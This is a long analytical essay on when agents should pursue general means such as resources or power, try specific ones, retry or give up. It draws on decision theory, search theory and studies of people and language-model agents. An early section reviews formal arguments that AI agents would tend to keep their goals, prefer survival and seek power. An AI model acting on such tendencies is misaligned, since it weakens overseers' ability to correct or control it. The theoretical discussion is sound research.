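### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Gallow objects mainly to the second premise of the general argument. He distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, £1,000 in cash would solve the traveller's problem, but she would miss the meeting if she went home to get it.

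To find out what rational agents would pursue, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. There is no reason to expect it to like one possible world more than another. How much it likes each world is independent of how much it likes the others, and is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.

In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. This is because any set of desires that favours seizing resources by some margin has an equally likely mirror-image set that favours leaving them alone by the same margin.

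Gallow does find three biases in other cases:

- With three or more actions, and desires that follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The relevant measure is √(Σ*P*²), where *P* is the probability of each world if the agent takes the action. It is 1 for an action with a certain result and 1/2 for one that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability.
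- In many sequential choices, the agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.
- It tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and all ten are equally likely to be its favourite, it should take today's only one time in ten.

Two prizes, *a* and *b*, illustrate the second bias. If the agent keeps its desires, it can choose either prize, but if it changes them, it will choose *a*. It therefore compares three possible worlds: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one it likes most, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't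 failing to take the means to a goal it has. But an agent can still foresee the change and prefer, by its present desires, to avoid it.

The third bias agrees with Turner and colleagues' results, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again if it plays and survives. Playing allows more choices later, so a random agent will probably play. Gallow also thinks that an agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it is hard to foresee what it will choose afterwards.

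### How much of the claim survives

One reply is that a more capable agent could acquire resources with so little downside that almost any end would justify the effort. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

A better reply is to question the assumption that desires are random. Gallow's agent may care about every detail of a world, including how it got there, so it is as likely to hate having money as to like it. The traveller, by contrast, wants to be at the meeting by noon and doesn't much mind which actions get her there. Gallow allows for such indifference in what he calls small-world decisions, but he thinks real agents may care about the route. An AI that loves calculating digits of π, for example, might not want to stop to gather resources. The less an agent cares about the route, the more reason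 it has to want general means.

Tarsney works out what follows if desires concern only final outcomes. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries it offers, meaning all the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. He then considers an agent with randomly generated preferences that maximises its expected utility:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first than the second.
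- If the first situation extends the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Whatever its favourite lottery in the smaller set, the larger set contains one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent would even accept a small risk of something bad to get there.

On this account, survival is usually at least as good as death, because a living agent can get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources fit the second case if they help with every end, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

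These results answer Gallow only where one situation offers everything the other does. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while one that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

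| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither position is more powerful for both agents. To say which one an agent will choose, one has to know something about its ends.

Convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most such agents to find that power tempting unless gaining it requires great sacrifices or they already expect to do very well without it. In a world with many competing agents, seeking power is risky and rules out other things they may want, so the general usefulness of power predicts less. Thorstad adds that even agents that pursue a general means may do so only up to a point. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if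 they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

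## When to try a specific means before a general one

A general means can be worth having and still be the wrong one to try first. Suppose the traveller needs her coach ticket and her phone is flat. She can charge it at the café, which would let her buy the ticket and do plenty of other things, or she can ask at the station kiosk whether they sell coach tickets. Most people would ask at the kiosk first. But "general" has two meanings here, and a rule of trying specific means before general ones suits one meaning better than the other.

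### Methods and resources

A general method works on many kinds of problem, and a specific one is tailored to a single kind. Someone who has forgotten the code to a bicycle lock can try every combination, which would open any lock of that type, or try the year they bought the bicycle.

Resources can also be general or specific. A charged phone, for example, has many more uses than a coach ticket. The forum essay *General v. Specific Planning* draws this distinction between resources. One of its examples compares a person who collects education, money and status without settling on a course of action with an inventor who gives up many generally useful things to reach a single goal.

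People usually have a general method already. Because it is slow, they have to decide whether to try a quicker, more specific one first. General resources are different because people normally have to acquire them. The essay suggests that in many pursuits people start with general resources and turn to specific ones later, as when someone learns about an industry before founding a company in it.

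Which order suits an agent also depends on how far ahead it can see. The essay's author plays chess by winning pieces, because extra pieces are useful in almost any position. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, readily gives up pieces for a particular advantage in position. The author can't recognise such positions or see far enough ahead to exploit them, and expects to play even worse by imitating AlphaZero. (A commenter adds that human grandmasters also collect pieces and sacrifice them only within limits.)

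### Why specific methods are often more powerful

In 1969, Allen Newell observed that methods tend to lose power as they gain generality. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, explain that generality means the range of problems a method applies to, and power means its efficiency in solving them. Newell reasoned that every extra condition in a problem statement is one more fact that a method can exploit.

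To adapt an example from Bennett and Dietterich, suppose someone wants a whole number *x* such that *x* + 3 = 10. A very general method is to generate whole numbers and test each one. With a different test, the same method would solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the first answer immediately but doesn't help with the second equation. Because subtraction uses the information in the test to generate the candidate, it produces no wrong candidates but is harder to reuse.

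A specific method can be much faster than a general one. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) describe DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of an organic molecule from a record of the fragments it breaks into. Its general method generated chemically plausible structures and predicted the fragments for each. The researchers estimated that specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster for one family of molecules.

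DENDRAL kept its general method alongside its specialised ones. It first checked whether it had a specialised method for the family of molecules in question. If so, it used that method to narrow the range of structures before the general method searched the rest; otherwise, the general method searched the whole range. An earlier design was too slow, partly because it consulted the full theory of fragmentation for every partial structure. A much cruder theory needed little computation and worked well for amino acids, but it failed on more complex molecules.

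Feigenbaum and colleagues call the trade-off between a method's generality and its power a kind of law of nature, but it can hold only among good methods. For example, trying the owner's birthday on a safe with a random code is a very specific method, but it is almost useless.

A little specific knowledge can sometimes provide most of the benefit. In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) had their problem-solving program, Soar, configure a computer order. With 232 rules and no guidance specific to the task, it took 1,731 decision cycles. Two additional rules cut this to 243, and eight more cut it to 150. This was only one small task, but it shows that an agent can sometimes combine specific and general methods by using a few specific rules to guide a general search.

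Newell and colleagues see general methods as the last resort when specific knowledge runs out. An agent also has to start with general methods on a new kind of problem, because it has no specific knowledge of it yet. Soar turned the results of its searches into new rules, so it gradually acquired specific methods by using general ones.

The mathematician George Pólya recommends a similar order for finding ideas. In *How to Solve It*, he compares the question "Do you know a related problem?" with the narrower suggestion to think of a familiar problem that has the same unknown, such as the length of a line. The narrower suggestion saves effort because the solver looks at only one part of the problem and considers fewer candidates. If no familiar problem has the same unknown, the solver can look for one with a similar unknown. Archimedes, for example, had no earlier solution for the surface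 area of a sphere, but he knew how to find the areas of cones and cylinders.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether to aim for generality or for ability on one kind of problem. In a history of disputes in AI, Newell (1983) recalls that the early programs each did one difficult thing, such as playing chess. In the mid-1960s, many researchers turned to small puzzles that required common sense, because they wanted generality. By 1975, interest had moved to programs with extensive knowledge of one subject. Most of these also relied on general search, and Newell says that those that didn't were solving problems that were very easy given how much knowledge they had.

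### Choosing the most specific rule

A program made of if-then rules needs a way to choose when several rules match. A common principle is to pick the rule with the most specific conditions. In the student notes *Conflict resolution*, for example, a rule for things that have wings and swim takes precedence over one for things that have wings.

Trying the specific rule first matters most when it disagrees with the general one. Birds normally fly, but penguins don't, so someone who learns that an animal is a penguin should conclude that it doesn't fly. They should still conclude that it has wings, because nothing about penguins contradicts that. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981) describes how such pairs of rules can arise when someone notices an exception to a general heuristic and formulates a narrower one that takes precedence over it.

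Specificity isn't always the first criterion for choosing a rule. According to its manual, the programming system LispWorks lets programmers rank several criteria, including priorities they set themselves and how recently a rule came to match. In the two standard strategies of the rule language OPS5, specificity is used last, only to break ties.

Extra conditions don't make a rule more reliable, so a specific rule based on three cases may be worse than a broader one based on three thousand. Choosing between two matching rules is different from choosing which means to try first. The program already has both rules and can apply either with almost no computation, so it only has to pick the better conclusion, whereas the traveller has to consider how much time and money each attempt would take and what she will do if it fails.

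### One task or several

Suppose that asking at the kiosk takes one minute and gets the traveller a ticket with probability 0.4. Charging her phone takes five minutes, and then she can certainly buy one. Her average times are:

- Kiosk first: 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 minutes.
- Phone first: 5 minutes.

She should start with the kiosk by the ratio rule, since 0.4/1 is more than 1/5. The kiosk being specific doesn't matter. If it had tickets less than 20% of the time, she should charge her phone first. She should also do so if finding out which kiosk to ask would take more than a minute, because starting with the kiosk saves only a minute on average.

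Now suppose she will also need a ticket for a local bus. Again she can make a one-minute enquiry that works with probability 0.4, but a charged phone would get her this ticket at no further cost. If she charges it first, both tickets cost her five minutes in total. If she starts with the kiosk and fails, she charges the phone and gets the second ticket free. If she succeeds, she still has a flat phone when she needs the second ticket, which then takes four minutes on average. The total is

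1 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 minutes,

so she should now charge the phone first. Success at the kiosk is worth less than before because it may only postpone the charging. With more tasks of the same kind, the difference grows:

| Number of tasks | Specific means first each time | General means first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 5.60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 6.24 minutes | 5 minutes |
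| Very many | 6.67 minutes | 5 minutes |

The traveller may not know whether she will need the second ticket. If the probability that she will is *q*, starting with the kiosk takes 4 + 1.6*q* minutes on average, so she should charge the phone first only if *q* is above 62.5%.

This calculation assumes she obtains the general means once and keeps it. A taxi is also fairly general, but she has to pay for every ride. If a general means of that kind took five minutes per task, using it for two tasks would take ten minutes, while trying the specific means first each time would take eight on average.

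Repetition can also favour a specific means. DENDRAL's researchers already had a general method but had to build the specialised ones. Drawing on Herbert Simon's work on organisations, Feigenbaum and colleagues say that whether a specialised routine is worth building depends largely on how often the problem recurs. Suppose a general method takes 30,000 seconds per problem, a specialised one takes one second, and writing the specialised one takes 100 hours. By the thirteenth problem, the specialised method will have saved more time than it took to write. Repetition favours a means that takes more work to set up but less to use, whether it is general or specific.

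An agent might avoid this investment by using a general procedure to produce specialised methods, but Feigenbaum and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between generality and power also applies to such procedures. DENDRAL's procedure derived specialised methods from the theory of how molecules break up. It worked only for one large group of compounds, and the researchers thought they might have to write another for the next group.

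### When the general problem is easier

In the cases so far, the general means has taken more effort than the specific one. But Pólya's inventor's paradox is that a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success. If so, the agent has no reason to try the narrower plan first.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 99 one by one takes 98 additions. Finding the sum from 1 to *n* for any *n* is easier. Pólya draws a rectangle with sides *n* and *n* + 1 and divides it with a zigzag line into two equal staircases. Each staircase has an area of 1 + 2 + … + *n*, so the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 99, this gives 4,950.

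His main example concerns cubes. He starts from the observation that

1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ = 100 = 10².

Checking a few more cases suggests that the sum of the first *n* cubes is always a square. This is hard to prove as it stands. A natural approach is to show that if the claim holds for one number, it also holds for the next, but knowing only that one sum is a square isn't enough to show that the next one is. For example, if one knows only that the first two cubes add up to a square, their sum could be 4, and adding the next cube would give 4 + 27 = 31, which isn't a square.

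Pólya then looks at which squares appear. They are the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which are themselves the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. This suggests a stronger claim:

1³ + 2³ + … + *n*³ = (1 + 2 + … + *n*)² = (*n*(*n* + 1)/2)².

Now the step from one number to the next is routine, because

(*n*(*n* + 1)/2)² + (*n* + 1)³ = ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2)².

The stronger claim says exactly what to add the next cube to. It is easier to prove and immediately implies the weaker one.

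The staircase illustrates a general means, because one formula replaces endless separate sums. The cubes don't quite do so, since both claims cover the same numbers and the stronger one is only more precise. In both cases, the solver has to notice a pattern before the ambitious plan becomes the easy one, and Pólya found the pattern in the cubes by working through specific cases. He adds that a more ambitious plan must rest on some vision of what lies beyond the immediate problem, and not on "mere pretension". Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox* points out that the reverse often happens, and that solving a specific problem first can suggest both a more general problem and its solution.

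The traveller would be in Pólya's situation if her phone needed only thirty seconds to charge, because the phone would then be quicker, more reliable and more widely useful than the kiosk. But she can't assume that the bigger project is easier without a reason to think so.

### When the end or the route may change

A specific means loses its value if the agent's end changes. Suppose the client might move the meeting to another town. A ticket for the ten o'clock coach costs £12, and a day pass for all coaches costs £18. If the traveller buys the ticket and the meeting moves, she will need another ticket at the last-minute price of £30. If the probability of a move is *q*, buying the ticket first costs £12 + £30*q* on average, so the pass is cheaper when *q* is above 20%. If she can ring the client before buying, she may not need the pass.

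Even with a fixed end, an agent may not know which route will work. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) compares two cases. A high-school student who wants to be a doctor knows the route, which is college, medical school and a residency, and can work on each stage in turn. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state electronic amplifier in 1940 knew of no such route. Nobody had built one, the first attempts had failed, and it wasn't obvious which assumptions were wrong.

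In the second case, Wentworth advises working on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that obstruct many different plans. For the amplifier, these included building prototypes quickly and finding ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Such work is general because it helps many plans, even though it may serve only one end.

For example, suppose there are five equally likely routes to the amplifier and only one will work. A step that belongs to only one route has a 20% chance of being useful, and a step that four routes share has an 80% chance. If both steps are equally valuable when useful, the shared step is the better place to start unless it requires more than four times the resources.

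The agent can count only the routes it has thought of, but Wentworth argues that a problem that remains a bottleneck under many different assumptions is more likely to remain one under assumptions nobody has considered. This is convincing if the routes differ a lot, and less so if they are all variations on one idea.

He also thinks that working on shared steps usually takes little extra effort, since they are probably part of whichever plan the agent would have chosen anyway. The future doctor might take a degree that is also useful outside medicine and still have a good chance of getting into medical school. But the railway passenger who buys an expensive pass and uses it once has paid for flexibility she didn't need. The value of flexibility depends on how likely a change is and how difficult or expensive it would be to adapt later.

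### Preparation that never ends

An agent that always pursued general means first might never get round to pursuing its end. There is nearly always more money to save or another book to read, and each would improve its chances a little. Defenders of P2B, the maxim of planning to plan better, recognise this danger and say that a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to its goal.

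This advice needs qualification. Suppose a prize starts at £1 and grows by £1 a day until the agent takes it. An agent that thinks only one day ahead will always wait for the bigger prize and get nothing, while one that takes any obvious direct action will take the prize on the first day and get £1. To get more than £1, an agent needs a deadline or some other reason why delay would leave it worse off.

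Delay usually does some harm, and each further round of preparation often helps less than the last. Say the traveller has a 50% chance of making her sale if she rings the client now. Every ten minutes she spends reading about the client's business would halve her chance of failure, but the client is getting impatient, so each ten-minute delay also lowers her chance of a sale by five percentage points.

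| Minutes of preparation | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 77.5% |
| 30 | 78.75% |
| 40 | 76.9% |

She should stop after half an hour, even though more reading would still teach her something. When the benefits shrink steadily, as they do here, she can compare what she would gain from the next ten minutes with what she would give up. If the benefits come all at once, as when a course is useful only once it is finished, she has to look further ahead.

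People may also tend to prepare for too long. *General v. Specific Planning* describes its author's strong reluctance to move from general plans to specific ones. General plans feel safer, even when they aren't, because they leave more visible options, and nobody blames a person for pursuing money or influence. Many people would think it foolish to commit entirely to one path. This is one person's experience, but it would explain why preparation can continue after it has stopped being useful. Defenders of P2B think realistic planners can usually prepare while watching for chances to reach the end itself.

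### When a failed attempt does damage

Trying a specific means first is attractive partly because the general one remains available if it fails. But a failure can make the next attempt more expensive, as it did when the traveller had to walk back from the ticket machine. Suppose she has now locked her keys inside her case of samples. She can try to open the lock with a hairpin, which takes one minute and works with probability 0.4, or go to a locksmith who can certainly open it in five. If the hairpin fails, it breaks off in the lock and the locksmith needs three extra minutes. Starting with the hairpin now takes

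1 + 0.6 × (5 + 3) = 5.8 minutes

on average, so she should go straight to the locksmith. The hairpin is worth trying first only if the damage would cost less than about 1.7 minutes.

The same calculation can include later tasks. Let *c* be the cost of the specific means, *p* its chance of success, *C* the cost of a general means that always works, and *D* the extra cost that a failure causes. Let *V* be the expected cost of the agent's later tasks if it doesn't yet have the general means, and assume that they cost nothing once it does. The specific means should come first if

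*c* + (1 − *p*)*D* < *p*(*C* − *V*).

For the kiosk and a single ticket, this gives 1 < 2, which is true. With the second ticket, *V* is 4 and the right-hand side falls to 0.4. With the hairpin, the left-hand side rises to 2.8.

If a failure would leave the agent with no way to reach its end, *D* has to include the value of that end. If the hairpin might ruin the samples, trying it first could be a bad idea even if it is easy and promising. General means can also restrict an agent. According to *General v. Specific Planning*, people who collect money and qualifications in order to be happy later may find that these restrict them and keep them from what they wanted. But people who pursue one specific idea of happiness may find that it doesn't make them happy and that they are no longer free to try something else.

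An agent therefore has good reason to try a specific means before a general one if:

- it already knows of a specific means that fits the case, or can find one cheaply;
- the specific means offers a better chance of success per unit of cost;
- it probably won't need the general means for later tasks, or would have to pay for it again each time;
- its end and its route are unlikely to change in a way that makes the specific means useless;
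- a failed attempt would do little damage to its other options.

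## After a failure: retry, switch or stop

The rules for ranking means were for an agent that tries each one only once. But a means that fails once may work the next time, so the agent has to decide how much a failure counts against trying it again. For example, the traveller plugs in her phone at the café and it doesn't charge. Either there is fluff in the phone's charging port or the café's plug is loose. Picking at the port with a toothpick clears fluff half the time, and pushing a loose plug in harder works four times in five. If she picks at the port and the phone doesn't charge, there may still be fluff in it.

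### Trying the same thing again

In *Discrete Sequential Search*, Black (1965) solved this problem for an object hidden in one of several places, and his solution works equally well for a fault. The object is in a given place with probability *p*. Each look there costs *c*, and a look in the right place misses the object with probability *m*. The agent wants the order of looks with the lowest expected cost.

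For the *n*-th look in a place to be the one that succeeds, the object must be there, the first *n* − 1 looks must miss it, and the next must not. The chance of this is

*p*(1 − *m*)*m*ⁿ⁻¹.

Black draws each plan as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the total cost so far, and the vertical axis shows the chance of having found the object by then. Each look adds a sloping line segment whose width is *c* and whose height is the chance given above.

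The agent takes a look only if every earlier look has failed, so each look's contribution to the expected cost is its own cost multiplied by the chance that the search gets that far. On the graph, this contribution is the area of a strip *c* wide that reaches from the height before the look up to 1. The plan's expected cost is the total area of these strips.

The sloping line divides each strip into a triangle below it and a remainder above it. Any plan with a finite expected cost must allow for endless looks in every place, since otherwise the search might never end. All such plans therefore contain the same triangles in different orders, and only the area above the lines can change. That area is smallest when the steepest lines come first. So the agent should rank every possible look by its steepness,

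*p*(1 − *m*)*m*ⁿ⁻¹/*c*,

and work down the list. The list never puts a third look in a place before the second, because each further look there multiplies the score by *m*, which is less than 1.

The agent can get the same order without a list by always choosing the look with the highest updated chance of success per unit of cost. Updating doesn't change the ranking because it divides every score by the same number, the chance that all the earlier looks would fail, as in the example of the ticket lost in one of four pockets.

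Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the fault is in the port (A) and a 0.4 chance that it is in the plug (B). The miss chances are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and each try takes a minute.

| Try | A: clean the port | B: push the plug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.064 |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | 0.003 |

The best order begins B, A, A, A, B, A. The port is more likely to be at fault, but she should start with the plug because pushing it is more reliable. If that fails, the chance that the fault is in the port rises from 60% to 0.6/0.68, or 88%. Cleaning the port often fails even when there is fluff in it, so one failure is only weak evidence that the fault is elsewhere, and cleaning remains the better option for three tries. After three failures, the chance that the fault is in the port is down to 48%, and she should go back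 to the plug.

This order takes about 2.68 tries on average, compared with 2.8 if she alternates between the two, starting with the port. If pushing the plug took three minutes because she had to move a table, she should clean the port twice before trying the plug.

Black assumes the chance of a miss stays the same from one look to the next, while Kadane and Simon let it vary. For example, a first twist may only loosen a stiff jar lid, making the second much more likely to open it. The agent should then score the two twists as a block, like the digger who had to get through a poor slice to reach a rich one.

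### Bad luck, a bad means or a shared cause

With her phone working, the traveller rings the coach company to book a seat, and nobody answers. There are three kinds of explanation, and each calls for a different response:

- **Bad luck.** The clerks are busy. The means is sound, so she should ring again.
- **An unworkable means.** The number is out of date. She should switch, and ringing a taxi firm would do.
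- **A shared cause.** Her phone has no signal. The call to the taxi firm would fail too, so she should switch to something that doesn't need a phone, such as asking a driver outside the station.

She doesn't know which it is, but further failures change the odds. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that the number is dead, a 10% chance that she has no signal, and an 80% chance that neither is true. If nothing is wrong, a call to the coach company gets her a seat 60% of the time. A call to the taxi firm works 40% of the time if she has a signal, and asking a driver works 25% of the time.

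| What has failed so far | Coach company | Taxi firm | Driver outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 36% | 25% |
| One call to the coach company | 37% | 32% | 25% |
| Two calls to the coach company | 23% | 28% | 25% |
| Two calls to the coach company, one to the taxi firm | 19% | 23% | 25% |

If the attempts take equally long and she always picks the option most likely to work, she rings the coach company twice, then the taxi firm, and then walks outside. This rule isn't necessarily the best plan when the result of one attempt is evidence about another, as with the ticket machine. She would do even better to check her phone's signal indicator.

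When one means fails, the others become more likely to work if each checks a different place for a fault that is in exactly one of those places. Their chances stay the same if the means succeed or fail independently, and drop if their success depends on a shared cause.

Kadane and Simon treat the first two cases together. If two means have chances *P* and *Q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

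*P* + *Q* + *kPQ*,

where *k* is 0 if they can't both succeed and −1 if they are independent. With chances of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 1 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Their results on the best order hold for both values of *k*, but they don't cover shared causes.

Even infants seem to distinguish some of these causes. In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions*, Gweon and Schulz showed infants an experimenter pressing a button on a green toy, which then played music. Each infant then received either that toy or a yellow one, but it never played music for them. Of the infants given the green toy, 64% handed it to a parent and 36% went for a third, red toy. Of those given the yellow toy, 79% went for the red one.

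The first group may have thought the toy was broken and wanted a parent to fix it, so in a second experiment every infant received the toy that the experimenters had used, and only its record of successes and failures varied. When the toy had worked for one adult and failed for another, 68% of infants first turned to a parent, compared with about 30% when it had worked only some of the time for the same person. The groups were small, with 83 infants in five conditions. But the difference makes sense, because an infant who is pressing the button wrongly will have the same trouble with the next toy.

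### Starting again from scratch

Some procedures make random choices, so the same problem may take a minute on one run and an hour on the next. An agent can abandon a slow run and start again.

Suppose a program takes one minute 90% of the time and 100 minutes otherwise, so that it takes 10.9 minutes on average. An agent that restarts it whenever a minute passes without a result needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, minutes. Restarting would not help with a program that always took ten minutes, and would make no difference to one whose chance of finishing in the next minute stayed the same however long it had been running.

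Very uneven running times make restarting worthwhile because long runs take up most of the time. Someone who checks on the program at a random moment will probably find it in the middle of a long run. The average time still to go at such a moment is

mean × (1 + CV²)/2,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example CV is about 2.7, so the current run has 46 minutes left on average, while a new run would take 10.9. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) uses this comparison to show that occasional restarts at random times save time on average whenever CV is above 1. Well-timed restarts can help even when it isn't. If the program is equally likely to take one minute or 100, CV is 0.98, but restarting after a minute cuts the average from 50.5 minutes to two.

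An agent that knows how the running times vary can work out the best moment to restart and use it every time. According to *First Passage Under Restart* (2016), no random rule for restarting gives a lower average. An agent that doesn't know can use a schedule that the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. It allows successive runs

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

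units of time. Whenever the agent has finished two more runs of one length, it does one of twice that length. It therefore spends about as much time on long runs as on short ones, and a fair share of it on runs close to the best length.

If the best fixed limit takes ℓ units on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ when ℓ is large. Without knowing the running times, no one can design a schedule with a much better guarantee. For example, suppose each run has an even chance of finishing after exactly four minutes and otherwise never finishes. Someone who knew this would stop each run at four minutes and need eight minutes on average, while the schedule takes about 22.

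People adjust how long they wait in roughly this way. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, participants waited for rewards of ten cents and could give up at any time and move on to the next. If *p* is the proportion of rewards that arrive before time *t*, and τ is their average delay in seconds, giving up at *t* earns

0.10*p* ÷ (τ*p* + *t*(1 − *p*) + 2)

dollars a second, where the 2 is the pause between rewards. The best time to give up was 20 seconds in one condition and 2.22 seconds in another. In a similar experiment, reported in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, people were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment when a few delays were extremely long as when delays were spread evenly.

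### What a restart throws away

AI agents based on language models don't quite meet two assumptions of the theory of restarts: that each run is independent, and that abandoning a run loses only time. An agent that retries with its failed attempt still in its context may repeat the mistake, but one that starts afresh loses whatever it had learned.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the first problem. With its figures for SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, a first attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time, but a retry that can see the failed attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time. Three attempts then succeed with probability

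1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 81.2%,

while three fresh starts would give 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%. The second figure is probably too optimistic. It treats every failure as bad luck, but some of the repairs that fail the first time are just too hard for the agent, and a fresh start doesn't make them easier.

Experiments in which agents actually restarted give mixed results. In one comparison in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that started over completed 58 of 60 goals correctly, while those that resumed completed 47. Starting over used 22% less energy per successful goal after early failures, but resuming used 24% less after late ones, when restarting meant redoing more work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites research on mathematical reasoning in which continuing did better than starting over with the same budget.

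The timing of a restart also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes 240 runs that were restarted, after seven steps on average, when a model predicted that restarting would help. The restarted runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% had they continued. But restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the overall success rate by an estimated seven percentage points, because many of those runs were going well.

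An agent can sometimes keep the useful part of a failed attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tested a coding agent that restarted when a run looked likely to fail. The agent solved 66.8% of its tasks when it restarted from nothing, barely more than the 66.6% it solved without restarting. It solved 71.8% when the new run could inspect the old one's edits and use or discard them, but couldn't see the reasoning behind them.

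### When another try isn't worth it

Black's searcher keeps looking until the object is found. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, adds a reward *R* for finding it and lets the searcher quit. He proves that if the reward is the same everywhere, the searcher never needs to depart from Black's order. At each point, it is best either to search where the updated chance of finding the object per unit of cost is highest or to stop.

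Deciding when to stop is harder. The searcher should certainly continue if the next look pays for itself, which means that

(1 − *m*)*pR* > *c*.

But continuing may be right even when no single look does. In Ross's example, a look costs 50 and the object is worth 100. It is in the first box with probability 0.4, where a look can't miss it, or in the second with probability 0.6, where a look misses it 35% of the time. The expected gain depends on how many looks the searcher is prepared to make:

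| Most looks allowed | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| No limit | 3.85 |

Someone who planned only two looks ahead would give up. The search is worthwhile because failing to find the object in the first box proves that it is in the second, where each further look gains 15 on average.

That reasoning relies on the object being in one of the boxes. If the end may be unattainable, each failure makes the next try less promising. Suppose a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, each try at a solvable problem has a 25% chance of success, a try costs £1 and a solution is worth £10. Another try pays only while the chance that the problem is solvable is above 40%, so the agent should quit after seven failures. If that chance starts at 50%, it should quit after two. The agent can safely look only one step ahead, because a try that isn't worth making now won't become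 worth making later.

The money already spent is irrelevant to the decision. Seven failures are a reason to stop because they are evidence about the problem, and they would be the same evidence if each had cost a penny. An agent that stops can still keep its end, and may do better to look for means it hasn't thought of.

When the reward depends on where the object is, an agent may even have reason to look in a place where finding it would gain nothing. In another of Ross's examples, the object is worth nothing if it is in the first box (probability 3/4) and 210 if it is in the second (1/4). Looking in the first box costs 5, looking in the second costs 10, and a look always finds the object if it is there. Going straight to the second box gains 42.50 on average. Checking the first box beforehand raises the average to 45, because the agent usually finds the object there and can skip the second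 look.

### When people give up

People do take the odds of success into account when they are told them. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave people water-jar problems, which involve measuring out an amount of water by pouring it between jars. Participants knew how likely a problem was to be solvable. In three experiments, they spent longer on unsolvable problems when that likelihood was higher, and also when there were more positions to explore.

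Without that information, people can persist for a long time. In *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, Coldren (2023) showed students pairs of abstract figures and asked them to work out which feature made a figure correct. In one problem no feature did, and the feedback was random. Students could quit after any trial, up to a limit of 64 trials.

| Condition | Students | Went on to the limit |
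|---|---|---|
| Get as many right in a row as possible | 67 | 69% |
| Continue until confident of the answer | 39 | 74% |
| Same, with the unsolvable problem first | 41 | 73% |
| Same, with "correct" on 25% of trials instead of 50% | 32 | 50% |
| Same as the third, with five minutes for all three problems | 41 | 46% |

Students quit more often when they had fewer apparent successes or less time, as Ross's model would predict. Coldren points out that, unlike Payne and Duggan's participants, these students didn't know that a problem might be unsolvable. For someone who is sure that an answer exists, as for Ross's searcher with two boxes, a failure only narrows down where to look. The students also had little to gain by quitting.

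Macchione and Coldren (2026), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance*, repeated the task with 183 students. On the unsolvable problem, the typical student's error rate settled after nine trials, but the student continued for another 47. The exact point at which the error rate settled depends on a threshold the researchers chose. Students who continued longer had somewhat higher scores on the ACT, a college admission test, so persistence that is wasted on one problem may be part of a habit that helps elsewhere.

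### AI agents that repeat failed actions

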